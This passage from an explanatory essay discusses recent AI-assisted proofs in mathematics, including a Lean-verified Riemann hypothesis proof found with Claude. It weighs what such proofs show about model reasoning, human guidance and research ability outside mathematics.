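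In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford called the proof the most significant achievement of AI in mathematics so far. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology described it as "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", although mathematicians had long expected that a proof would require new concepts. The AI proof relied partly on techniques that Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł had pioneered.

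Other claims are harder to assess. On 26 October, OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in particle physics, but withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists examined it. Until others can read the proof, it isn't evidence of what the model can do. Three days later, mathematicians at a meeting at the Royal Society complained that AI companies keep some results secret and publish others in papers that people can barely understand.

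### A proof with a human guide

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof after running several independent checkers, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

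Alpöge contributed a good deal. In his announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he writes that he was already combining two ideas in a simpler setting and guided the work to the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him. Among other steps, it proposed the length of a crucial chain of transformations called theta lifts. The argument derives from one that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used for a related problem.

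Alpöge also admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense", as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports. He therefore probably didn't supply those parts himself. He works for the company that makes Claude, so his account of who did what isn't independent. Even if it is accurate, the proof doesn't show that Claude could have solved the problem without a mathematician to choose the approach. The unit distance proof is better evidence that a model can work on its own, although the problem was less famous.

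### Research without a proof checker

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that this ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming. Both fields have clear problems and reliable ways to check answers, which help in training and testing models.

A small study of AI research gives this view some support. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. As with open problems in mathematics, the agents couldn't have copied the answers from a published paper. Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents fail, and researchers may be particularly demanding about work on their own questions. Still, agents that can build and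 run experiments may be unable to work out which experiment would answer the question.

Mathematicians face a similar difficulty when they decide what to prove. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their benchmark tests whether models can solve problems, not whether they can find good ones. They cite Litt, who writes that in his own work, discovering the statement of a crucial lemma (an intermediate result) is often much harder than proving it. A model that solves an open problem may have to find such lemmas, but someone else has already decided that the main question is worth answering.

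### New proofs from known ideas

The verified proofs show that language models can produce solutions that are not in their training text. The proofs are still consistent with Kambhampati's broader idea of approximate retrieval, since a new proof can consist of familiar pieces. The unit distance proof used established number theory, and the quasi-Riemann proof combined known ideas.

But human mathematicians work this way too. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often recombine existing techniques, and that a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change that everyone had missed. Experts may need a long time to decide whether a proof contains an important new idea. Calling a new combination of known techniques retrieval would mean calling a lot of published mathematics retrieval too. If it counts as reasoning instead, these models can reason, at least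 on some problems.

A correct proof shows that its conclusion follows, but not how the model found the proof. The model might have reached its 18-page proof in the unit distance problem by recognising that the Gaussian integers are only one of many number systems that could produce a suitable arrangement of points. It might also have reached the same proof by trying one standard tool after another until something worked.
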